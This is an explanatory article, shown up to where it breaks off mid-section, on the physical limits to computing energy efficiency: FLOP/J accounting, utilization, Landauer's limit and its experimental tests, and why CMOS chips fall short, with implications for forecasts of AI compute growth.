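# Physical limits on computing energy efficiency and their bearing on AI forecasts

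## Compute, energy and efficiency: the quantities and their units

The energy efficiency of computing is the amount of computation a machine performs per unit of energy. Engineers have improved it since the first electronic computers, but physics limits how much further they can go. For example, erasing one bit of information must release a small minimum amount of heat, called Landauer's limit.

Developers have improved AI systems partly by using more and more computation, and the machines that do this computation draw a lot of electricity. Ostrovsky estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts as of mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the growth of computing power, and some laws and treaty proposals single out AI models by the amount of computation used to develop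 them. How accurate those forecasts are and how well those rules work depend partly on how much computation a given amount of electricity can power.

### Operations and joules

The usual unit of computation in AI is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. A floating-point number is stored as a few digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation. Current AI models consist mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters, and training or running them takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, so a FLOP count describes the work fairly well. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, counts that step as two FLOP, which matches how chip makers quote speed. Counting it as one halves the total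 for the same work.

FLOP is an amount, like a distance, and FLOP/s is a rate, like a speed. The amounts are large enough to need shorthand, such as 1e26 for a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Training a recent frontier model takes roughly 1e26 FLOP. Ostrovsky estimates that everyone on Earth, doing one operation per second each, would need about 400 million years to do that many.

Energy is measured in joules. Lifting an apple one meter takes about one joule. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, and a kilowatt-hour, the unit on electricity bills, is 3.6 million joules. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady draw of roughly 1.2 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt data center draws as much power as about 83,000 households.

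From here on, efficiency means operations divided by energy, measured in FLOP/J. This is the same quantity as the "FLOP/s per watt" in chip specifications, because a watt is a joule per second and the seconds cancel.

### Precision

FLOPs differ in precision, depending on how many bits the computer uses to store each number. The formats FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are named for their number of bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish at most 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. With fewer bits, each operation is less exact but uses less energy, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. On most AI chips, going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the rated speed at about the same power.

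A FLOP/J figure means little unless the number format is known. Part of the reported progress in efficiency comes from the move to shorter formats. Epoch AI does not correct for this in its counts of training operations, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. A single project may also use several formats. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained a large open-weight model, measuring the training against its chips' 16-bit speed but doing some sensitive steps in 32 bits. The company built the finished model to run in 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

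### One identity

The quantities so far fit together in a single line:

operations (FLOP) = efficiency (FLOP/J) × power (W) × time (s)

Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts for 90 days and machines that do 1e12 FLOP/J. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the machines use 7.8e14 joules, or 216 gigawatt-hours, and perform 7.8e26 operations. The power and duration are realistic, since by August 2025, according to Epoch AI, the largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts and many lasted more than 100 days.

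Since the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier training runs was growing 4- to 5-fold a year. Over the same period, the efficiency of leading chips improved about 40% a year, and runs got 26 to 50% longer each year. Dividing 4.5-fold growth in computation by 1.4 for efficiency and by another 1.4 for duration gives about 2.3, close to the 2.2-fold annual growth in power that Epoch AI observed directly. A ceiling on FLOP/J matters to a forecast mainly because, if efficiency stopped improving and nothing else changed, power would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year to keep the same pace.

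### Utilization

The 7.8e26 in the example assumes that every chip works at its rated peak for all 90 days, which does not happen. The share of peak that a run achieves is its utilization. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the standard formula for model FLOPs utilization, or MFU:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP needed per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}$$

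A token is a word or piece of a word. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, adds about four more operations per parameter.

Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilization for large training runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on clusters of NVIDIA H100 chips. Reflection AI got only 21% with Beam when the run was going smoothly, and 18% averaged over all the steps executed. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters on any one token, and moving tokens between the chips that hold different experts probably explains some of the gap.

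Those percentages leave out the time when the run was not progressing. Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual AI chips) for 21.9 days, and only 77% of that time went into steps that counted toward the final model. The run had to recover from interruptions 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour to get the machines back near full pace. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%. A direct count gives a similar figure: six operations times 23.4 billion active parameters times 23.8 trillion training tokens is 3.3e24 FLOP, about 13% of the 2.6e25 the GPUs could have done at peak over the whole period. The 100-megawatt example would shrink from 7.8e26 operations to about 3.1e26 at 40% utilization, and to 1.0e26 at Beam's rate.

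Much of the loss comes from moving data, because arithmetic units stall when memory or the links between chips cannot deliver numbers fast enough. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* points out that the "GPU utilization" reading can stay high during these stalls, because it measures whether the chip is busy, not how much arithmetic it completes. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, compares chips for inference (running a finished model) on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s.

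A chip may also be unable to reach its advertised peak. *LLMQ* (2025) describes a test in which NVIDIA's L40S, a data-center chip, ran a single huge matrix multiplication, which is about the most favorable task for a chip. It reached 270 trillion FLOP/s, against an advertised 362 trillion. Two consumer cards in the same tests slightly exceeded their specifications.

### System boundary

An efficiency figure also depends on the system boundary, which is the set of components whose energy use is counted. The narrowest boundary includes only the circuit that does the arithmetic, and researchers often use it when reporting on experimental devices. A chip maker's figure covers the whole chip. A data center owner also pays for the energy used by the rest of the server and by cooling, and for the energy lost in power conversion.

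Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4e12 FLOP/J in FP16, which is the chip's rated speed divided by its rated power of 700 watts. But a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total power to the power that reaches its computing equipment, accounts for the rest of the building's power use. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes on computing clusters use an average PUE of 1.14 for AI facilities in the United States in 2023, against 1.43 for American data centers as a whole. The table shows the H100's efficiency after each of these steps. Its last row also includes 40% utilization and an average draw of three quarters of peak, the proportion that Epoch AI uses for training.

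| What the figure includes | Power per chip | FLOP/J (FP16) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip only, at rated speed and power | 700 W | 1.4e12 |
| Chip plus its share of the server | 1,275 W | 7.7e11 |
| The above plus cooling and power conversion | about 1,450 W | 6.7e11 |
| The whole facility during a training run | about 1,090 W | 3.6e11 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost four. Both are valid, but mixing them causes errors. Multiplying 100 megawatts, measured at a data center's meter, by the chip-only figure of 1.4e12 operations per joule gives 1.1e27 operations in 90 days, whereas the bottom row gives 2.8e26.

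Google's measurements of live traffic also show that the energy figure depends on what is counted. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 of that, the processors and memory beside them used 0.06, and idle machines on standby and the building's overhead used about 0.02 each. A narrower method, of a kind common in earlier studies, counts only the AI chips and samples only the most efficient tenth of data centers. It gave 0.10 watt-hours for the same median prompt. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message includes a share of the energy spent earlier on developing the model.

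### Training compute and effective compute

"Compute" means computing power or the operations it performs, and training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. When a developer does not publish the figure, outsiders can count operations from the model's size and training data, as above for Beam, or multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, utilization and running time. Epoch AI's example of the second method is an image model from 2020, trained for about 2,500 chip-days on hardware rated at 1.25e14 FLOP/s. With an assumed utilization of 0.3, that gives 8.1e21 FLOP. These estimates are rough, and even those that Epoch AI labels "confident" have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction.

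Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, a 1e26 FLOP run that uses it counts as 3e26 FLOP of effective compute. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter put the gain at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, after finding published estimates that ranged from 1.1 to 300. A physical ceiling on FLOP/J limits how many operations a power plant can support, but not how much developers can learn to do with each one. Forecasting models therefore tend to keep physical and effective compute separate, as Epoch AI does with its "physical FLOP" and "effective FLOP".

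Forecasters count operations because training compute has tracked capability better than most things one can measure from outside, and because signs of it appear early. A large data center needs permits and is visible in satellite pictures long before anyone trains a model in it, which is why Epoch AI tracks such sites. Lawmakers count operations for a similar reason, since a developer can calculate the operations in a planned run but can't test the model's abilities until it exists. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 1e25 operations.

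Epoch AI notes, however, that the count misses distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a larger one, as well as the computation spent generating synthetic training data and running the models that grade the answers of the model being trained. Distillation can make a large difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability using 3% of the teacher's training compute.

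### Physics, engineering and price

People who argue about how efficient computing will become are often answering different questions. One is how many operations per joule are physically possible. The answer depends on the kind of machine. A conventional chip turns its signal energy into heat at every step, so its maximum efficiency is lower than that of a design that recovers some of that energy.

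Leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and a broader set of chips 26%, so a tenfold gain takes about seven years at the faster rate and ten at the slower. These trends do not show where the gains will stop. A physical limit sets a maximum, but it does not show when, or whether, chips will reach it.

Energy efficiency also depends on what buyers will pay for. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours and $490 million to train. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed, the electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the total. Most of the money goes on hardware. At those prices, a chip that used half the energy but cost a quarter more would be a poor bargain, and a device close to the physical limit could fail commercially just because it was slow.

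Even where electricity is cheap, a developer may not be able to get all the power it wants. Ostrovsky describes companies that could not get grid connections quickly enough and turned to on-site gas turbines. An operator limited to 100 megawatts with a model due in 90 days can do more computation only by improving efficiency, so a more efficient chip may be worth much more than the electricity it saves.

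## Landauer's limit: the least heat for erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a standard value such as 0, using a procedure that doesn't depend on the bit's previous value.

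### Deriving the limit

The simplest derivation uses a memory that the physicist Leo Szilard imagined in 1929, a box containing a single gas molecule. The box sits in a room at temperature T, and a thin partition divides it into equal halves. A molecule on the left stands for 0, and a molecule on the right stands for 1. Resetting the memory to 0 takes three steps:

1. Slide out the partition, which ideally takes no work. The molecule now wanders through the whole box, and nothing in the box shows where it started.
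2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so this takes work.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston. The molecule is now on the left, wherever it began.

A single molecule at temperature T in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. If the whole box has volume V, the work of pushing the piston halfway is

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2$$

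The room keeps the molecule at a constant temperature, so the molecule's average energy does not change and all of the work must pass into the room as heat. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14e-21 joules and the limit is 2.9e-21 joules, so a joule is enough for at most about 3.5e20 erasures.

The limit applies to any device, not only a piston. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives it from the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids total entropy from falling on average. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and a bit that is certainly 0 has an entropy of zero. Erasing the bit therefore lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q entering a room at temperature T adds Q/T to the room's entropy, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

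### Logical and thermodynamic irreversibility

An operation is logically irreversible if its output doesn't always determine its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. If all four input pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits and the output carries 0.81, so a gate that discards its inputs loses 1.19 bits. At 300 kelvin, that loss releases at least 3.4e-21 joules of heat. Landauer's argument sets no minimum for a NOT gate, because flipping the output recovers the input.

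A process is thermodynamically irreversible if it raises the total entropy of the machine and its surroundings. This doesn't always coincide with logical irreversibility. A NOT gate on an ordinary chip is logically reversible, but the chip drains charge from a wire and turns its energy into heat, so total entropy rises. A very slow reset of a random bit is logically irreversible, but it only moves k ln 2 of entropy from the bit to the room, so the total stays the same. Letting the piston back out slowly would even return the work, drawing heat from the room and leaving the bit random again.

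Most bits inside a computer aren't random in this sense, because the machine calculated them from other bits that it still holds. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* treats the loss of such known, correlated information as a separate case, in which total entropy must rise. Suppose a machine holds two copies of a bit. It could use one copy to set the other to 0, which loses no information and has no minimum heat. If it resets the second copy without using the first, it releases kT ln 2 of heat that it could have avoided.

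Experiments support the distinction. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which researchers moved charge through a resistor and lost much less energy than kT ln 2 when they erased no information. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a review, reports a loss of 0.01 kT from a logically reversible operation on a bit that held 30 kT of energy.

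### What experiments have measured

Nobody tested the limit directly for about fifty years, partly because 3e-21 joules is too little heat for a thermometer to measure. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from a particle's recorded path and the forces on it, as *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) explains.

Bérut and colleagues ran the first such test of erasure in 2012, using a silica bead two micrometers across in water. A laser beam switched 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometer apart and held the bead at one or the other. At high laser power, the energy barrier between the points was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, slid the water cell sideways so that drag pushed the bead toward the 0 side, and raised the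 barrier again.

They repeated the erasure a few hundred times at each setting. The average heat fell as the push got longer, and the fitted curve leveled off at 0.72 kT. This is close to the theoretical 0.69 kT, though each measurement had an uncertainty of 0.15 kT. The result excludes the heat from changing the barrier, which was about a tenth of the limit in simulations.

Some of the individual erasures released less than the limit, and in some the bead took heat from the water. Dillenschneider and Lutz (2008), in *Memory erasure in small systems*, had predicted this, because at such a small scale the heat varies widely from one run to the next. The limit applies to the average. It also assumes that the erasure works. If only a fraction p of attempts end in the right state, the minimum drops to

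$$kT\,[\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)]$$

At an 80% success rate, the minimum heat is 0.19 kT. Bérut and colleagues measured 0.26 kT in a series with about that rate, which is still above the minimum.

A second group of experiments used a cantilever, a tiny springboard whose tip can rest in either of two positions. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, created the two positions with a feedback circuit and ran 2,000 erasures at each speed. Extrapolating to very slow erasure gave a heat of 0.695 ± 0.012 kT. Erasures lasting about 100 milliseconds released only 10% more heat than the limit, while the bead had needed about 30 seconds to get close to it.

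The newest result, from October 2026, uses a superconducting vortex, a whirl of current around a thread of magnetic field, in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) pushed the vortex back and forth between two resting places and measured the work per cycle, which was as low as four times the limit when they pushed hard. They could only simulate erasure, which took about five times the limit at 150,000 cycles a second, and they expect about ten times at 250 million. In some slow cycles the measured work fell below the limit, but the vortex was then hopping between its resting places by itself, so it couldn't have stored a bit.

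All of these figures count only the heat from erasing the bit and leave out the energy used to run the equipment. In the bead experiment, for example, 15 milliwatts of laser light for 40 seconds is 0.6 joules, roughly 1e20 times the heat the team measured. The experiments show that the limit is about right for the bit itself, but they provide very little evidence about how much energy a working memory uses.

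Landauer's limit can also seem to fail when the accounting covers only part of the process. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a bead memory with two unequal wells, in which an erasure could take less work than kT ln 2. Resetting the bead to the roomier well takes little work, but moving it back to the smaller one later takes extra work. Similarly, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a machine with a ready supply of blank memory could record data with almost no heat, because the memory has already been erased. They therefore apply the limit only when a machine reuses its memory and the energy for clearing it is counted.

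### Erasing quickly costs more

The bead and the cantilever both got close to kT ln 2 only when the erasure was slow. For a memory with heavy friction, like the bead in water, the average work for an erasure that lasts a time τ is

$$W = kT\left(\ln 2 + \frac{B}{\tau}\right)$$

so doubling the time halves the excess. B depends on the device and on how well the operator steers it. With good steering it is roughly the time that the particle would take to drift from one position to the other by random motion. For the bead, B was about 8 seconds, so getting within 10% of the limit would take about two minutes.

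Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, measured the same relationship with a cantilever in air and found a B of about 4 milliseconds. The excess followed 1/τ when erasure took much longer than the cantilever's settling time of about two vibrations. Faster erasures left too little time for heat to escape, so squeezing the memory warmed it, as pumping warms the air in a bicycle pump, and the minimum work rose from 0.69 kT toward 1 kT. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, traced the extra work in low-friction memories mainly to this heating. In high-friction memories, it comes mostly from drag.

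Barros and colleagues also trained a neural network to control the erasure. When the erasure lasted one vibration, the network's method took a quarter of the work of the simple method and failed in at most about 1% of cases, while the simple method often left the bit in the wrong state.

B falls quickly as size decreases, because drift time grows with the square of the distance, so a B of seconds or milliseconds doesn't mean that fast chips can't get near the limit. Electrons in a transistor can drift ten nanometers in well under a picosecond, so the B/τ term for the bit itself could be small even at billions of operations a second. Charging and discharging the wires uses additional energy.

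### John Norton's objections

The philosopher John Norton has been the most persistent critic of Landauer's principle. One of his objections, made with John Earman, concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The usual answer is that the demon has to remember what it saw, and the heat from erasing its memory cancels the gain. Earman and Norton replied that Landauer's principle is derived from the second law, so it can't be used to defend that law. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Charles Bennett, the IBM physicist who did most to develop the usual answer, considers this the objection with the most merit.

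The circularity matters much less for computers, since anyone who already accepts the second law can use it to derive the minimum heat. Researchers still dispute whether the principle adds anything to that law. According to *Landauer's Principle*, another review, Buffoni and colleagues argue that it is a stricter bound than the second law, while Lairez has proposed a memory that would allow a bit to be erased without releasing that heat.

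Norton's other objection, in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), is that a process on the scale of single molecules doesn't reliably run forward unless something biases it, because thermal fluctuations can carry it backward too. He assumes that a system's chance of being in a state is proportional to the number of microscopic arrangements that make up the state, and that entropy is k times the logarithm of that number. Odds of 19 to 1 in favor of finishing then require an entropy increase of k ln 19, or 2.9k, about four times the k ln 2 of Landauer's principle. Norton concludes that most of the entropy created at this scale comes from suppressing fluctuations, and that the standard proofs wrongly leave them out.

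He accepts a minimum heat for what he calls strong erasure, in which the same procedure works for both values of the bit and leaves the surroundings in the same state either way. If the surroundings may keep a trace of the old value, he finds no minimum. His example is turning Szilard's cylinder by ninety degrees. The molecule's horizontal position no longer shows the bit, but its vertical position does.

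In 2007, Ladyman, Presnell, Short and Groisman published the proof that Norton attacked most directly. They assumed a probabilistic second law and assumed that some processes, including the expansion of a one-molecule gas, can run with negligible waste. Norton said that fluctuations rule out the second assumption. Ladyman and Robertson answered in 2014 that he hadn't established this, though they agreed that the assumption was a concern.

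Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, gave a proof that doesn't need it. He works with averages over many runs, as stochastic thermodynamics does, so fluctuations are part of the calculation. If one procedure resets two distinguishable states to the same state, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the entropy costs for the two starting points, he proves that

$$e^{-\delta_1/k} + e^{-\delta_2/k} \le 1$$

If δ₁ and δ₂ are equal, each must be at least k ln 2. A designer can lower the value for one starting point below k ln 2 only by raising the other above it: if δ₁ is 0.1k, δ₂ must be at least 2.4k, and the average rises to at least 1.2k. Myrvold concedes that if every molecular process dissipated as much as Norton thinks, the theorem would not establish any *extra* dissipation from erasure. He argues that they needn't, because a process can come arbitrarily close to reversible even with large fluctuations.

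Much of the disagreement seems to be about what to count. Myrvold treats the pistons and fields as external controls and leaves out whatever drives them. Norton includes everything in a single system that has to run by itself, so the driver also needs a bias to keep moving forward. Both calculations could be right for the system each one covers. One driver, such as a shared clock signal, might serve a billion bits at once, in which case its few k of entropy per step would add almost nothing per bit.

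The dispute matters fairly little for estimates of computing efficiency. If Norton is right, resetting a bit releases a few times more heat than kT ln 2, so an efficiency ceiling based on kT ln 2 is somewhat too high.

### Colder machines

The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer lowers it. At 4.2 kelvin the limit is 4.0e-23 joules, about 70 times lower than at 300 kelvin. Even at five times the 4.2-kelvin limit, the simulated vortex bit would use 2.0e-22 joules per erasure, less than a tenth of the room-temperature limit.

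But the heat has to go somewhere, and moving heat from a cold place to a warm one takes work. An ideal refrigerator that removes heat Q at temperature T_cold and releases it at T_room uses

$$W = Q\left(\frac{T_{room}}{T_{cold}} - 1\right)$$

If Q equals kT_cold ln 2 and the refrigerator is perfect, erasing the bit and removing the heat take exactly kT_room ln 2 in total, so running the machine cold saves no energy. Real refrigerators need several times the ideal work. With refrigeration included, the vortex bit's 2.0e-22 joules becomes at least 1.4e-20 joules of electricity, five times the limit at 300 kelvin. Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration also considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

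Cooling can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as eliminating resistance in wires. A machine in naturally cold surroundings has a lower limit, though a freezing day on Earth lowers it by only 9%. Deep space is much colder, but the heat a radiator can shed falls with the fourth power of its temperature. Running at 30 kelvin instead of 300 would cut the heat per erasure tenfold but reduce the radiator's output per square meter 10,000-fold, so the same rate of erasures would need 1,000 times the radiator area.

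### Quantum speed limits

Discussions of the ultimate limits of computing often mention two other results, but neither constrains real machines. The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how fast a quantum system can move between distinguishable states, to about 6e33 changes a second per joule of energy in the system. Bremermann's limit applies similar reasoning to mass and allows about 1.4e50 bits a second per kilogram. Both set a maximum speed for a given amount of energy held, and a machine can keep using the energy it holds, so neither sets a minimum on the heat it must produce. Real chips also run far below these speeds, since even a switch holding only kT at room temperature could change state 2.5e13 times a second, thousands of times faster than an ordinary chip's clock.

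### From erasures to FLOP/J

Converting the limit to FLOP/J requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, makes this estimate for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits. Forethought raises this to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3e20 erasures per joule by 10 gives 3e19 FLOP/J.

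The allowance for intermediate steps is much too small for a conventional chip. A simple circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers has about 320 gates, made up of 64 AND gates that multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and 56 small adders that combine the results. Adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes about 160 more. The next operation overwrites each gate's output, and the chip doesn't use the fact that those bits could be worked out from the inputs, so it erases up to one bit per gate. A multiplication and an addition therefore take up to about 480 erasures, or 240 per operation, which gives a limit of about 1.5e18 FLOP/J.

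That is 20 times lower than Forethought's figure. The count is rough, since engineers have more compact designs and many of the gates' outputs carry less than a full bit. An 8-bit floating-point unit has a smaller multiplier but needs extra circuits to line up the numbers before adding them. I don't expect any of these corrections to bring the count anywhere near 10.

Forethought's figure is too low, however, for a machine that uses uncomputation, which clears intermediate bits without erasing them. Such a machine has to erase only the information that is missing from the final result, and in AI that is very little per operation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers takes about 2e9 operations, but the two matrices hold only 1.6e7 bits. Even if the machine erased both matrices afterwards, it would erase less than 0.01 bits per operation.

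So 3e19 FLOP/J lies between what ordinary logic gates could reach and what a reversible machine could. For ordinary gates, about 1e18 FLOP/J is easier to defend, but even that assumes each erasure dissipates only kT ln 2, and a conventional switch needs far more energy than that to work reliably.

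## Why conventional chips stop short of Landauer's limit

Nearly all current processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, which builds logic from two complementary kinds of transistor. A transistor is a switch controlled by voltage. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) simulated a transistor of the newest type in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* and found that switching it takes 30 to 50 attojoules (aJ, 1e-18 joules). Landauer's limit is 0.0029 aJ at 300 kelvin, so the transistor uses more than 10,000 times as much.

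### Charging and discharging

The simplest CMOS gate is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. One of its two transistors connects the output to the supply voltage V, and the other connects it to ground. The input turns one on and the other off. The output is a wire leading to the inputs of other gates. The inverter outputs a 1 by charging the wire and those inputs, and a 0 by draining that charge to ground.

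A wire's capacitance, C, is the charge needed per volt. To charge the wire to a voltage V, the supply delivers a charge of CV at that voltage, which takes energy CV². Half of that energy is stored on the wire, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor that the charge passes through. When the gate later drains the wire, the stored half becomes heat in the other transistor. A full cycle therefore turns CV² of energy into heat, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Nanoelectronics* derives. A transistor with less resistance produces the same heat, because it carries a larger current for a shorter time. Reversible circuits avoid most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually.

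Mamaluy and colleagues calculate that their transistor's gate has a capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64e-18 farads). At 0.7 volts, CV² is then 31 attojoules.

Wires add much more to the energy of switching. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 200 attofarads per micrometer, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the Epoch AI paper behind the best-known estimate of the CMOS ceiling. A third of a micrometer of wire therefore takes about as much energy to charge as the transistor itself. Making wires thinner and packing them closer hardly changes the capacitance per micrometer, which stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement in which wires accounted for roughly half the energy of switching, and they think the share has grown since.

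CMOS gates also waste energy in two smaller ways. For an instant during each switch, both transistors conduct and current runs straight from the supply to ground, which in one measured inverter added 20% to the energy used for charging and discharging. Transistors also leak current when they are off. If each of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100 leaked 10 nanoamperes at 0.65 volts, the chip would lose 520 watts, most of its 700-watt rating. Newer transistors leak less because the gate wraps around the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current, and so controls it better. Ho and colleagues cite one such design that would leak only about 0.01 watts across the whole chip, though designers of fast chips accept more leakage than that.

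### Why the voltage can't fall freely

The energy goes with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves three quarters of it. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, and efficiency improved almost automatically. This practice is known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. In a talk on a US Department of Energy roadmap, Kaarsberg (2024) said those automatic gains ended around 2005. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) were already projecting how chips would shrink at a constant voltage.

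What stopped it was leakage. An off transistor holds back electrons with an energy barrier, and a voltage on the gate lowers the barrier. The electrons have a spread of thermal energies, and the fraction with enough energy to cross a barrier of height E is about exp(−E/kT). A gate voltage V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so it can raise the current by at most

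$$\frac{I_{on}}{I_{off}} \le e^{qV/kT}$$

At 300 kelvin, kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so changing a transistor's current tenfold takes at least 26 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts, of gate voltage, however well the transistor is made. At 75 °C, a more typical temperature for a working chip, the minimum is 69 millivolts.

*Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, a set of nanoHUB lecture slides, uses the example of a transistor that must carry 100,000 times more current when it is on than when it is off. That takes 300 millivolts, or 60 for each factor of ten. To save energy, a designer can lower the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, but each 60-millivolt reduction increases leakage tenfold. *CMOS and Beyond* (2015) attributes the end of voltage scaling to this exponential dependence. Chips also need some voltage beyond the threshold to drive a strong current. One analysis that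 Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 volts to deliver the current.

Chips can run at lower voltages if they run slowly. Borkar, of Intel, reported these measurements from a test processor:

| Supply voltage | Clock speed | Million instructions per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 915 MHz | 1,240 |
| 0.45 V | 60 MHz | 5,830 |
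| 0.28 V | 3 MHz | 1,500 |

At 0.45 volts the processor was almost five times as efficient as at 1.2 volts. It was barely more efficient at 0.28 volts than at 1.2 volts, though it would have been 18 times as efficient if only CV² mattered. Each instruction took so long that leakage used up nearly all of the energy saved. De, Vangal and Krishnamurthy (2016), also of Intel, say efficiency is highest near the threshold voltage for this reason. Calhoun (2006) measured a signal-processing chip that was most efficient at 0.35 volts, where its clock ran at only 10 kilohertz.

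Running chips slowly also raises hardware costs, which already make up most of the cost of AI computing. A 60-megahertz processor does about a fifteenth as much work as a 915-megahertz one in the same time, so the buyer needs about 15 times as much silicon for the same output. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* notes that commercial chips have stayed at around 0.7 volts, but that may be starting to change. Lammers reports that TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, considers its 2-nanometer process substantially more efficient below 0.6 volts.

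### Logic at a tenth of a volt

A CMOS gate can distinguish a 0 from a 1 at supply voltages down to 2 ln 2 × kT/q, about 36 millivolts. *Supply-Voltage Scaling Close to the Fundamental Limit Under Process Variations in Nanometer Technologies* describes chains of 1,000 inverters that worked at 50 and 60 millivolts after researchers balanced the two kinds of transistor. But an inverter chain is much easier to run at such low voltages than a processor.

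More complicated circuits are harder to run at low voltage because no two transistors are exactly alike, and at low voltage a small difference in threshold voltage causes a large difference in current. A working gate strengthens its signals, so a slightly weak 1 at the input becomes a stronger 1 at the output. A gate with badly mismatched transistors fails to do this. Designers long assumed that one failed gate would ruin the whole circuit, which would rule out large circuits at these voltages.

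McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, found in simulations that it usually doesn't. They tested four kinds of adder and multiplier at 84 to 136 millivolts. At such low voltages a failed gate passes on a slightly weaker signal, and the next healthy gate repairs it. The circuit gives wrong answers only if a whole cluster of k gates fails together, so for a circuit of N gates

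$$P_{circuit} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} N \, P_{gate}^{\,k}$$

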